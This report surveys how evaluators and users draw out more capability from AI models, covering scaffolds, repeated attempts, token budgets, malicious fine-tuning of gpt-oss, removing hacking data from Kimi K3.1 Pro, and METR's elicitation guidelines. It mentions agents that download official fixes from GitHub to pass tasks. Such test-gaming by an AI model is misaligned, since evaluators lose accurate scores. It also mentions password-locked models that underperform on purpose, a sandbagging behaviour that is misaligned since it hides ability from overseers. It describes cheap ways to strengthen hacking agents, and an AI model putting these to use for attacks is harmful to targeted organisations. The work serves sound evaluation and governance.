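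In another coding study, the scaffold affected token use more than the score. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. Each task was worth 2 points, and only the largest score gap came close to statistical significance.

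*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a larger test of three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold again mainly changed the cost, although one model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), none of the four models scored higher in any of three fuller scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent, and one scored 29.3 points lower in Codex.

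Changing the scaffold can have little effect on a model's average score but large, opposite effects on different kinds of task. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used programming tasks that were private or very recent, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's own scaffold and a general-purpose one differed by only 1.25 points over 80 tasks. But Anthropic's scaffold scored 9.0 points lower on the 61 tasks from real software projects and 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest problems.

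The pattern needs a new test because Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and because two agents had disagreed on almost a third of the 80 tasks in an earlier round. The pattern did not appear with GPT-5.5, which solved every contest problem in both scaffolds.

More tools and helpers can make an agent worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* takes tasks an agent can attempt with a small set of tools, written instructions ("skills") or specialist sub-agents, then enlarges the set in stages without changing the model. Agents sometimes failed tasks they had solved with the smaller set, perhaps because they had more options. In the worst case, with extra sub-agents, performance on the earlier tasks fell by 34.7% on the benchmark's measure.

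A new tool can also raise a score without making the model better at the task. The agents in Liu and Han's early runs could use the web, and in 71% of attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the official correction from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs. Zheng and colleagues found official corrections in the project histories stored with some of their tasks. When they removed these, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points.

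### Why the studies disagree

An analysis by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues seems at first to contradict the coding studies. It uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which lists the score and cost of agents on several benchmarks. Most of the 18 models were tested in both a general-purpose scaffold and one specialized for the benchmark.

After accounting for benchmark and cost, the researchers found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the choice of model did. In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The researchers estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold per year, so such a scaffold is worth roughly two years of progress.

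This result is about how much performance a given sum of money buys. It fits fairly well with the coding studies, where scaffolds also differed more in cost than in success. However, most of the specialist scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so it is hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the benchmark's, and some may suit that benchmark and little else. Gundlach and colleagues add that the size of the gains depends on the general-purpose scaffold they used for comparison, and that many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better if it had lacked tools.

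The choice of baseline also explains much of the disagreement between the other studies. A better scaffold can gain 50 points over a chat window without tools, or over a connection that corrupts most of the answers. METR, like Liu and Han, compared scaffolds that already let the model run commands, see the results and try again, which seems to be nearly all a capable model needs for most programming tasks.

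The gain from a better scaffold also depends on the context budget, because good memory management helps less when there is plenty of room. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed only how a scaffold shortens old tool results and what it does when the agent gets stuck. With a context limit of 20,480 tokens, these changes raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Yao and colleagues let the context grow to 200,000 tokens before their scaffolds had to shorten anything.

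Time limits can have a similar effect. With Claude Opus 4.8, the general-purpose scaffold in Arjmandi's study reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, while Anthropic's reached it once. Eleven of those 32 runs had already produced a correct solution, and the study counted them as successes. If it had counted every timeout as a failure, the general-purpose scaffold would have looked clearly worse.

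The best scaffold also varies by model family. In the GAIA experiment, dividing the work among a planner, an actor and a rater helped Anthropic's models on the harder questions but did not help Google's or OpenAI's. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in the simple ReAct loop and GPT-5 in the more elaborate Triframe.

To measure a model's maximum ability, Gundlach and colleagues therefore advise testing it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. The benefit may be modest if all the scaffolds are sound. Yao and colleagues used one group of tasks to pick the best scaffold for each model, then compared these choices with a single shared scaffold on other tasks. Picking a scaffold for each model raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points and hardly changed the average score.

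### Whether better models gain less from scaffolds

If scaffolds mostly make up for a model's weaknesses, the choice of scaffold should matter less as models improve. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76 (−0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). But the share of tasks that the strongest model completed in full still varied by about 9 percentage points between scaffolds.

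In the blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, micjm (2026) reached a similar conclusion using data from Ramp, a software company. Ramp tested models in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, scored 9.8 points lower in the generic scaffold, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.4 points lower and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.4 points higher. But general ability explained only about 30% of the variation in this difference among 13 models, and the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

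Starace had predicted the same pattern, but the results were mixed. On the harder GAIA questions, Anthropic's most capable model, Opus, had a larger gap than its mid-sized one, whether or not the failed runs were counted. This may be because a scaffold can't make much difference on tasks that a model always or never solves. Without the failed runs, Opus's gap was 3 points on the easier questions and 28 on the harder ones. A model that solves 95% of a benchmark will show a small gap there, even if its gap on harder tasks is large.

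This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about the same in every scaffold on Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks. It solved 36 to 38 of them, which left some room to improve. Developers now train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, which scaffolds used to handle, so a better scaffold adds little to what the model can already do.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how a new model can make an elaborate scaffold unnecessary. The benchmark consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and finishing levels in fewer moves earns a higher score. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) collects the scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 on the public games in a simple scaffold, then 100 in scaffolds that outside researchers wrote afterwards. A later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9 on the official leaderboard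 in a simple scaffold that only preserves its earlier reasoning.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, the gain was very large, and it came from scaffolds written by people who had not trained the model. They could study the public games, so their scaffolds might do less well on new ones. But the case shows that someone could still write a much better scaffold even when the existing ones differ little.

### Scaffolds that models write for themselves

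Scaffolds can be improved by automated search instead of by hand. A model edits the scaffold's code, the new version is tested on a set of tasks, and the model uses the results to make further changes. The gains can come from tricks that work only on those tasks, so a fair test needs tasks that were not used in the search.

Lehmann and Vahdati ran such a test on ARC-AGI-3. They used nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, and had each build a scaffold three times. The model began with little more than instructions for connecting to the games. It wrote a complete scaffold, played five games through it, read the records and revised the code, then repeated the process. Every version also played 20 other games, whose results the model never saw.

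The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the practice games but only 2.80 points on the unfamiliar ones. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the average benefit could be zero. Some individual scores changed much more than the average. The researchers retested selected scaffolds and confirmed that revisions had raised one score by about 31 points and lowered another by about 17.

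The models changed the scaffold every time, although they could have kept the old version. Keeping whichever version had scored best on the practice games would have raised the average gain on unfamiliar games to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68). Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule only after seeing the results, so it still needs a proper test.

Human designers are still well ahead of models at building scaffolds for this benchmark. The scaffolds that Claude Opus 5 wrote at its highest tested effort averaged about 40 on the unfamiliar games, while the same model scored 100 with a scaffold developed under human direction. The human designers could choose from more games for tuning, and their scaffolds kept a complete record of play. Claude Opus 5's scaffolds relied mostly on code written in advance and rarely called the model during a game.

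Other searches have had mixed results. Lehmann and Vahdati cite one in which 39 of 40 updates went through without trouble while success on the test tasks fell by 14.5 points. They also cite RRSI, a system whose gains carried over to new tasks after 20 to 40 rounds. It limits the size of each edit and rejects changes whose benefit could be chance. Two revisions may be too few, and the rule for accepting a change may matter as much as the ability to write one.

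Zheng and colleagues used Meta-Harness, another automated method, to improve GenericAgent. Its score rose by about 3 to 7 points, depending on the model, but they measured this gain on the same tasks that had guided the search.

Poor transfer offers limited reassurance about safety, because someone with a single harmful goal only needs a scaffold that works for that goal. They can search for one by testing candidates on the task itself, provided there is a way to tell whether an attempt has worked. A program can check within seconds whether it has broken into a test server, but not whether a biological weapon would work.

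The search can also be inexpensive. Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment used roughly $18,000 worth of model time for 27 separately built scaffolds, their revisions and about 2,000 games.

### The dispute over unused capability

People disagree about whether existing models could do much more than anyone has yet got them to do. Those who think so point out that evaluators do not specialise in building agents, while companies whose products depend on agents work hard on scaffolds, presumably for good reason. They add that an evaluator who makes only a modest effort may give false reassurance, while one who builds the best possible agent and publishes it makes everybody's models more capable.

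Sceptics reply that commercial scaffolds mainly make models more useful in everyday work with a person. They expect a better scaffold to raise scores on self-contained, automatically scored tasks less than another six months of training by the developers would. METR's work on GPT-4 in 2024 supports them, since it added far less than OpenAI's training did. A 2026 study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues also supports them. It found that a fixed model's score did not improve significantly over 35 successive releases of one scaffold, while its token use nearly doubled. Liu and Han, who cite that study, found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well in a year-old release of Claude Code as in the current one.

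The case that models have a lot of untapped capability is stronger for training than for scaffolds. Reasoning training, which Epoch AI estimated to improve models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, showed that models could do far more than developers had previously got them to do. Some sceptics accept this and agree that more such gains may be possible.

Most of the 2026 comparisons cover programming, so it is less clear how far the evidence on scaffolds applies to other tasks. Developers have trained their models heavily on programming, and many companies have refined scaffolds for it. The big gain on ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, came on games that were new to the models and had no good scaffold yet. METR raised the same concern in 2024, suggesting that dangerous abilities may lie further from the tasks that developers have already optimised, and that easy improvements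 may therefore remain.

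## What a user can add with a small budget

Besides giving a finished model a better scaffold, an outsider without a research laboratory can pay for more attempts, let each attempt run longer, or use the model's own output to improve its instructions, its scaffold and, if the weights are public, the weights themselves. Researchers have measured these methods most closely on computer hacking, partly because hacking exercises need no physical equipment and a program can score them.

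### Repeated attempts and a reliable check

The simplest method is to run the model on the same problem several times and keep any success. Evaluators measure the effect with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. They usually make more than k runs and calculate the probability from all of them. If c of n runs succeed, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

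where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random are all failures.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 3 of 12 runs, so its pass@1 is 25%. Of the 495 ways to choose 4 of the 12 runs, 126 contain only failures, so its pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%. With the same model, a user who can afford four attempts will solve the task about three times as often as a user who can afford one. To score a whole benchmark, evaluators average over its tasks. If the model failed a second task in all 12 runs, its pass@4 for that task would be 0 and the average for the two tasks would be about 37%.

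Extra attempts are useful only if somebody can recognise a successful one. A user who asks for ten business plans can't easily tell which of them would work. Capture-the-flag hacking exercises avoid this problem. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, where only someone who has solved the challenge can read it, and a program checks the answer. Real intrusions often have an equally clear sign of success, because the attacker can tell whether they have gained access.

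The same check can also separate successful runs from failed ones, so that the model trains only on the successes. It can also score competing versions of a prompt or scaffold without a human judge.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models benefit from having their answers checked. The study, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, let six models submit up to 999 answers to each task. In one condition the models learned whether each answer was right, and in the other they learned only that it had been saved. Repeated submission improved scores on all five benchmarks. Knowing whether an answer was right mattered most on a set of real software problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A programmer may have automated tests that show whether an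 answer is right, but a person with an unanswered scientific question has no answer key, so the exam result probably overstates how much extra attempts would help them.

### Improving a hacking agent for under $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues measured how far someone could improve a hacking agent with very little computing power. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag exercises. They allowed no help from people, stronger models or outside information, so that any improvement would come from the model and the feedback it got from the exercises.

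The researchers used three sets of exercises. Two, with 200 and 40 tasks, came from university and professional-style competitions. The third, InterCode CTF, came from a competition for high-school students. The researchers removed 10 of its tasks that were impossible to solve as set, for example because a server no longer existed, and kept 54 for practice and 36 for testing.

They tried five methods. The compute figures in the table are hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, and refer to the 36 test tasks of InterCode CTF.

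| Method | What the compute pays for | H100 hours | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated attempts | Up to 33 fresh starts per task | 8 | Large gain that shrinks with each further attempt |
| Longer runs | 40 rounds of action and feedback instead of 20 | 2.5 | More success per attempt, with no further gain beyond 40 rounds |
| Revised prompts | Up to 15 attempts, with a new prompt after each failure | 8 | Largest gain |
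| Training on its own successes | Practice runs, fine-tuning and a final test | 7.1 | Better than the original model for any number of attempts tested |
| Revised workflow | The model rewrites the steps that the scaffold follows | About 2 per revision, plus 1.3 for the final test | Some better versions, but very uneven results |

Repeated attempts and longer runs each helped on all three sets of exercises. The researchers tested the other methods only on InterCode CTF.

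To revise a prompt, the model read the record of its latest failed attempt and wrote advice for the next one, such as what to stop doing and what to try. This took only one extra step per attempt and worked better than starting again, presumably because fresh attempts often repeat the same mistake. The agent also sometimes issued the same command over and over, and in those cases a longer run only gave it time to do so more often.

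For self-training, the model attempted each of the 54 practice tasks once and succeeded on 33. The researchers fine-tuned it on only those successful runs. After five passes through this data, it did better on the test tasks, which it had not trained on. After ten passes, it did better still on a single attempt at the practice tasks, but its answers became less varied. Repeated attempts depend on variety, so the ten-pass version fell behind when it had many tries. Someone who combines self-training with repeated attempts therefore loses part of the benefit of each.

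The original agent had an average success rate of 0.58 with one attempt per task. With a budget of 8 H100 hours, which cost less than $36, the best method raised this to above 0.81, a relative increase of more than 40%. On 36 tasks, that is roughly eight more solved. The improvement came from revised prompts, not from the training on 33 runs.

The comparison is between one attempt before and up to 15 after, so part of the gain comes from trying more often. But prompt revision still did better than the 33 ordinary attempts the same budget would buy, with fewer than half as many. The test used only 36 exercises, and the published confidence intervals account for variation between runs but not for the choice of exercises, so a different set might have given a noticeably different figure. The model was also far from the frontier and the exercises were easy, so the study is better evidence that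 a small budget can produce gains than that gains of this size are typical.

Wei and colleagues also explain why returns diminish. Earlier research found that the average success rate after k attempts often follows a curve of roughly exp(−a·k^(−b)), where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the tasks. If a model solves half its tasks at the first attempt and b is 0.5, it solves about 71% within four attempts and 84% within 16, so the first three extra attempts add 21 percentage points and the next twelve add only 13.

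They recommend that evaluators keep raising the number of attempts and the length of runs until scores stop rising, and publish evidence of this plateau. In hacking tests at the time, the government evaluators of OpenAI's o1 reported results for 10 attempts, OpenAI reported 12 for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic reported 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of these tests included prompt revision or self-training.

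### Targets that cannot be reset

The gain of more than 40% assumes that the agent can return to the starting point after every failure. This is realistic when the agent is analysing a program on its own machine, because it can restore the files. On a live system, failed attempts can have lasting effects. After several failed logins, the system may lock the account or record more of what the visitor does, which makes the next attempt harder.

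For such targets, Wei and colleagues count only the first attempt. That rules out repeated attempts and prompt revision, the two most effective uses of the budget. A user can still let the single attempt run longer, or prepare beforehand by training the model or improving its scaffold on similar practice tasks. Preparation helped in their experiment but used most of the 8 hours, and self-training left enough for at most three attempts per task.

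A small budget therefore adds much less against a live, monitored target than against something a user can copy and study in private. How much this limits the danger depends on how much of an attack can be done in private. Many organisations run the same software, and anyone with a copy can look for flaws in it without alerting anybody. Using a flaw against a particular organisation is a separate step that allows fewer retries. An evaluation that reports only pass@k on resettable exercises will overstate the model's chance of successfully using a flaw, and one that reports only pass@1 will understate its ability to find one.

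### Larger token budgets

Wei and colleagues used a small model and spent a few dollars. AISI has since tested stronger models on longer tasks with much larger budgets. It measures effort as the total number of tokens a run uses, including everything the model rereads at each step.

In the hacking tests by McFadyen and colleagues, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag exercises, and five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Each model had five runs per task, with up to 50 million tokens per run for the exercises and 100 million for the network attack. A simple scaffold replaced old parts of the record with a summary whenever the context filled up. It reported success to the model but gave no hints about partial progress.

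Many tasks needed a large share of these budgets. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some only with 50 million. AISI found that no model could finish The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. When METR tested GPT-4 agents in 2024, extra tokens had stopped helping by 500,000. METR's tasks were different and easier, but current models also seem much better at making progress over long runs.

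A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens, and leaves short tasks unaffected. The measured time horizon is then too short, and the error may look like a natural ceiling on the model's ability.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in inference compute improved performance by about the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, reaches a similar conclusion and advises evaluators to use large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

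Newer models generally gain more from a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues used the same scaffold to compare three generations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside hacking. The later models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. This is roughly the opposite of the pattern for scaffolds, where the strongest models often seem to gain least. A developer that keeps the same token limit from one model to the next may therefore underestimate each new model by more than it underestimated the previous one.

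The best way to spend the tokens depends on the task. Several short attempts in parallel helped most on exam and medical questions, where the model just writes an answer. They helped least when the model had to work with files and programs, where a new attempt discards all the earlier work, so one long run is often better.

A larger budget does not always improve results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took completed runs and calculated what each agent would have scored with a lower spending limit. On Cybench, the set of 40 hacking exercises that Wei and colleagues also used, success rose with the budget because agents had time to explore and more chances to recover. On a defensive test, in which agents search records to investigate security incidents, higher spending brought no meaningful improvement. Agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the key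 information. One benchmark of each kind is too little evidence to conclude that larger budgets favour attackers. Defenders also search their own software for flaws, and they can check whether they have found one as clearly as an attacker can.

A strong enough model may not need a large token budget for shorter tasks. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it measures their hacking time horizons, but Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still solved nearly all the longest tasks in that test, which take a person up to 12 hours. The tasks are therefore too easy to show what a larger budget would add for these models.

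AISI deliberately kept its methods simple, so its scores are minimums even at the highest budgets. Outsiders will try things that one team has not thought of. An evaluator can use their ideas through crowdsourced elicitation, an open contest with a prize for the agent that gets the most out of a model, much as software companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The large gain from outside researchers' scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3 suggests how much many independent attempts can find. But a contest usually rewards the best result without recording how many failed approaches came before it, and the winners may combine a better model, a better scaffold and their own knowledge of the tasks, so the score doesn't measure how much a given model gained from a given effort.

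### What growing inference compute does to a release-time test

Many AI rules identify powerful models by their training compute, on the assumption that more training means more ability. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford University philosopher Toby Ord argues that this link weakens if users can add ability later by paying for more inference compute. He cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute can improve performance by the same amount as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute.

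In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference compute. At a constant rate, each tenfold increase in inference compute would then be worth about a 5.6-fold increase in training compute, because 5.6^4 is roughly 1,000. A regulator that looked only at models trained with more than 10^26 operations would miss the smaller model.

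Nobody could afford to run a popular service with 10,000 times the usual compute per request, but a person who wants to misuse a model may need only a few answers. Ord points out that using up to 100,000 times the usual compute is conceivable for just a few tasks, and that the model could suddenly perform those tasks at the level of a later generation. The relevant budget for a safety test is therefore what a determined user would spend on one important problem, which may be very different from what an ordinary customer spends.

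If good performance requires a lot of inference compute, having the weights is worth less to someone who can't pay to run them at scale, so Ord expects both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models to fall somewhat. But the risk may rise for misuse that needs only a few successes, because more models can reach the necessary performance. An earlier version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), said that rapid growth in inference compute at deployment would lower the importance of open-weight models, without the qualifier "somewhat".

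The weak point of the argument is that it needs gains to continue as inference compute grows. Ord notes that gains often level off after compute has grown by a few powers of ten, and that getting past the plateau takes substantial research and engineering. His example needs four powers of ten, or 10,000 times the compute. AISI's budgets were one to three powers of ten above the usual ones, and on some benchmarks the extra tokens added little. The argument is strongest for tasks with many steps and for tasks with objective answers, such as mathematics and programming. On a task that nobody can check, 10,000 times the compute mostly produces more unverified answers.

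Ord advises regulators to assess models with significant inference budgets rather than relying on quick answers. As a practical way to do this, McFadyen and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a curve of performance against tokens instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the end, the test stopped before the model reached its limit. A flat curve is more reassuring but not conclusive, because a time limit or poor handling of the context can also flatten it.

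### Fine-tuning a model to find the worst case

More attempts and longer runs do not change a model's weights. An outsider can also retrain an open-weight model on material chosen for a harmful purpose. This can weaken the model's refusals as well as change its abilities.

OpenAI tried to measure the effect of fine-tuning on ability before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether a hostile user could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High", the company's capability threshold for serious risk, in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

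OpenAI trained its own open-weight model as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them with access to web browsing. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag exercises. They then ran the same risk tests on these versions as on other models.

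The fine-tuned versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below High in both areas. gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capability available from open-weight models, but not substantially, and on most of the biology tests an existing open-weight model scored about as well or better. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High even after this training. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, but the company did not release the fine-tuned versions.

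One strength of the design is that OpenAI used its own training methods, which were better than almost any outsider's, so a small group with the same weights in August 2025 would probably have achieved less. OpenAI also measured what a hostile user might get the model to do, instead of what the model did on the day of the test. Few pre-deployment assessments had attempted this.

METR advised OpenAI on the risk assessment. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR published a summary of its input that autumn and ran its own capability tests of gpt-oss-120b. Outside advice was useful because OpenAI ran the study, judged the results against its own threshold and decided to release the model.

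A worst case found in 2025 is only the worst that one team could produce with that year's methods and data. The weights will stay in circulation, and later users can train the old model on the output of much stronger ones. This kind of fine-tuning already brought a large gain in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, and today's models can produce better training data than those of 2023. The comparison with o3 ranks the two models, but it doesn't show how much room was left below the threshold.

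The comparison with other open-weight models measures the harm that one release adds to what is already available. This is sensible for a single decision, but if every developer applies the same test, each can release a model slightly stronger than the last, and the total harm can grow a great deal without any one release counting as a substantial advance.

### Whether a removed ability can be trained back

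A developer can also try to leave a dangerous ability out of the model. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related data from training but kept general programming skills, because it did not want its open-weight release to extend the limits of hacking ability. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4.

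Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how the decision came about. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. It traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and compared the resulting model with a version trained with them.

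The comparison used an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts per task. The version with the security data solved 90.5% and the released version 81.0%. Constantin (2026) adds in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, solved 85.7%.

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security data and by 47.7 points without it. More than four-fifths of the improvement in hacking therefore came from something other than the material Moonshot removed, most likely general training in programming and long tasks. The filter may also have missed some security material, in which case removing all of it would have reduced the improvement further.

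Moonshot's comparison doesn't show whether someone could now restore the missing 9.5 points, because the company trained both versions itself. A direct test would fine-tune the released weights on security material and record how much training it took to reach 90.5%. Evidence from other work mostly suggests that the points could be restored.

The model still solves four-fifths of the tasks, so it can produce plenty of successful runs for self-training. Wei and colleagues got a measurable improvement from 33 such runs. K3.1 Pro may also have more security knowledge than its score reflects. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it a post-trained version of K3, so the removal probably left in place whatever K3 had learned about security earlier. Developers have also added abilities in whole fields to finished models before. Google, for example, greatly improved PaLM at hard mathematics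 by fine-tuning it on scientific papers, though this cost more than most fine-tuning.

However, a model can train on its own successes only where it sometimes succeeds, and after the removal it may always fail at the affected tasks. An outsider would then need other people's solutions or a stronger model to learn from. Even expert fine-tuning has limits. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's researchers could not bring their model up to the level of o3. Nobody had filtered a particular ability out of the gpt-oss model, though, and it may simply have been too weak.

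Cost also limits who can retrain a model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 90 times as many as the model that Wei and colleagues improved for $36. Retraining a model that large requires many expensive chips and people who know how to use them, which a well-funded group could obtain but most individuals could not.

Such a group might not bother with retraining. DeepSeek's model, with no retraining, scored higher than K3.1 Pro on the same test, and a user of either model can raise its success rate by allowing more than three attempts. For abilities that are mainly knowledge, a search tool may supply some of what the training left out. Removing data is likely to protect best when the missing ability depends on long practice, general training does not bring it back as a by-product, and no other open-weight model already has it. Hacking in late 2026 fails at least the last two of these conditions.

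## Testing for capability a model could be made to show

Users can spend years getting more out of a released model, while an evaluator usually has weeks. In March 2024, METR published example guidelines for estimating what a model could do with moderate further effort, without doing all of that work. The evaluator does some basic elicitation, studies why the model still fails, and adjusts the score to account for failures that others could easily fix.

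Active elicitation allows for what later users may do and also makes the test harder to game. METR notes that an outside evaluator may suspect the developer of adjusting the model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping the underlying ability.

### METR's procedure

The evaluator starts by fine-tuning the model, at least enough for it to follow instructions, use tools and work as an agent. The evaluator also gives it the best available scaffold, which must at least let the model reason step by step, run commands, see the output and handle tasks longer than its context window. If a new model is noticeably worse at these basics than older ones, the evaluator needs to improve the fine-tuning or scaffold before relying much on the test results.

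The evaluator then needs two separate sets of tasks. The evaluator runs the agent on one of them, the development set, reads the records, finds the main causes of failure, changes the training or the scaffold, and runs the agent again. This continues until the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure, or has dealt with the five most important and new types keep appearing.

The agent then attempts the test set, which the evaluator has not used for tuning. A scaffold can easily fit its practice tasks too closely, as happened when models wrote their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3. METR used this division in its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), with a held-out test suite of 83 tasks and a development suite for improving the scaffold.

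### Sorting the failures

After the test, the evaluator reads the record of every failed run and writes down the cause. METR sorts these causes into three groups and treats each differently.

| Failure | Examples | On the development set | On the test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, repair the run and continue, or count the run as a pass |
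| Real | The model misunderstands a tricky technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in its context | Make a serious attempt to fix it | Let it stand |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browsing tool misreads certain websites | Fix the most important cases, or decide to treat them as spurious | Let it stand, or correct it if the evaluator chose to treat it as spurious |

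A spurious failure has an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks, while the fix for a tradeoff helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, telling a model to check its work less reduces token use on a long task but lets more errors through on a delicate one.

METR's main test for a spurious failure is whether an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it. The mistake should also recur in the same direction. If a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, a line in the prompt may be enough to correct it. If it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will need, it has poor judgement, and METR counts the failure as real. METR treats missing knowledge similarly. Not knowing today's date is a spurious problem because the same sentence in every prompt would solve it, but a fact that only one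 task requires can't be supplied that way.

The term "real" is slightly too strong, because METR applies it to any failure without an obvious fix, including failures that might be fixed by a scaffold nobody has built yet. Some "real" failures will therefore disappear after release, which is one reason to add a safety margin to the corrected score.

### How a score of 40% can rise

Suppose a model passes 20 of the 50 tasks in a hypothetical test set, a raw score of 40%. The evaluator reads the 30 failed runs and finds 12 spurious failures. The model refused in five of them, the scaffold cut off the instructions in four, and in three the model stopped to wait for approval from a person who wasn't there. Of the other 18 failures, seven are tradeoffs and 11 are real.

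If the evaluator counts the 12 spurious failures as passes, the score rises to 32 out of 50, or 64%. If the evaluator instead fixes the problems and reruns those tasks, the model may still fail some of them for other reasons. If it passes eight of the 12, the score is 28 out of 50, or 56%. An evaluator who counted both the 12 spurious failures and the seven tradeoffs as passes would report 39 out of 50, or 78%.

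The guidelines allow quite different scores for the same model. Rerunning gives the most accurate score but takes more work. Counting failures judged spurious as passes is quick and errs on the side of caution, although METR warns that it may overestimate the model if some of those failures were real. An overestimate may lead a developer to restrict a harmless model, which is usually a smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous one.

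METR based the groups on its experience of working with models. At the time, it had not carried out a full evaluation by this method, and it had not confirmed by experiment that the groups were natural ones or that failures in them would respond to elicitation as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Checks on the result

Because the evaluator has so much discretion, the guidelines list warning signs. One is large variation between runs of the same task. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, for example, may mean that the instructions have two plausible readings or that the agent sometimes crashes. The success rate should also fall from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest. Many failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and a few successes on very hard tasks may be lucky guesses.

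If the agent scores much higher on the development set than on the test set, the evaluator may have tuned it too closely to the development set. METR then advises also testing a less finely tuned agent, in case the tuning has lowered the test score. If the score drops significantly after the evaluator removes or repeats faulty runs, METR treats this as evidence of gaming, because correcting spurious failures should only raise the score.

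The evaluator can check the whole procedure by applying it to a familiar model such as GPT-4 and seeing whether the score is reasonable. A harder check uses a "password-locked" model, which its makers have trained to act like a weak model unless the prompt contains a password. If the elicitation is good enough, locking the model should not change its final score. METR suggested this check but did not require it.

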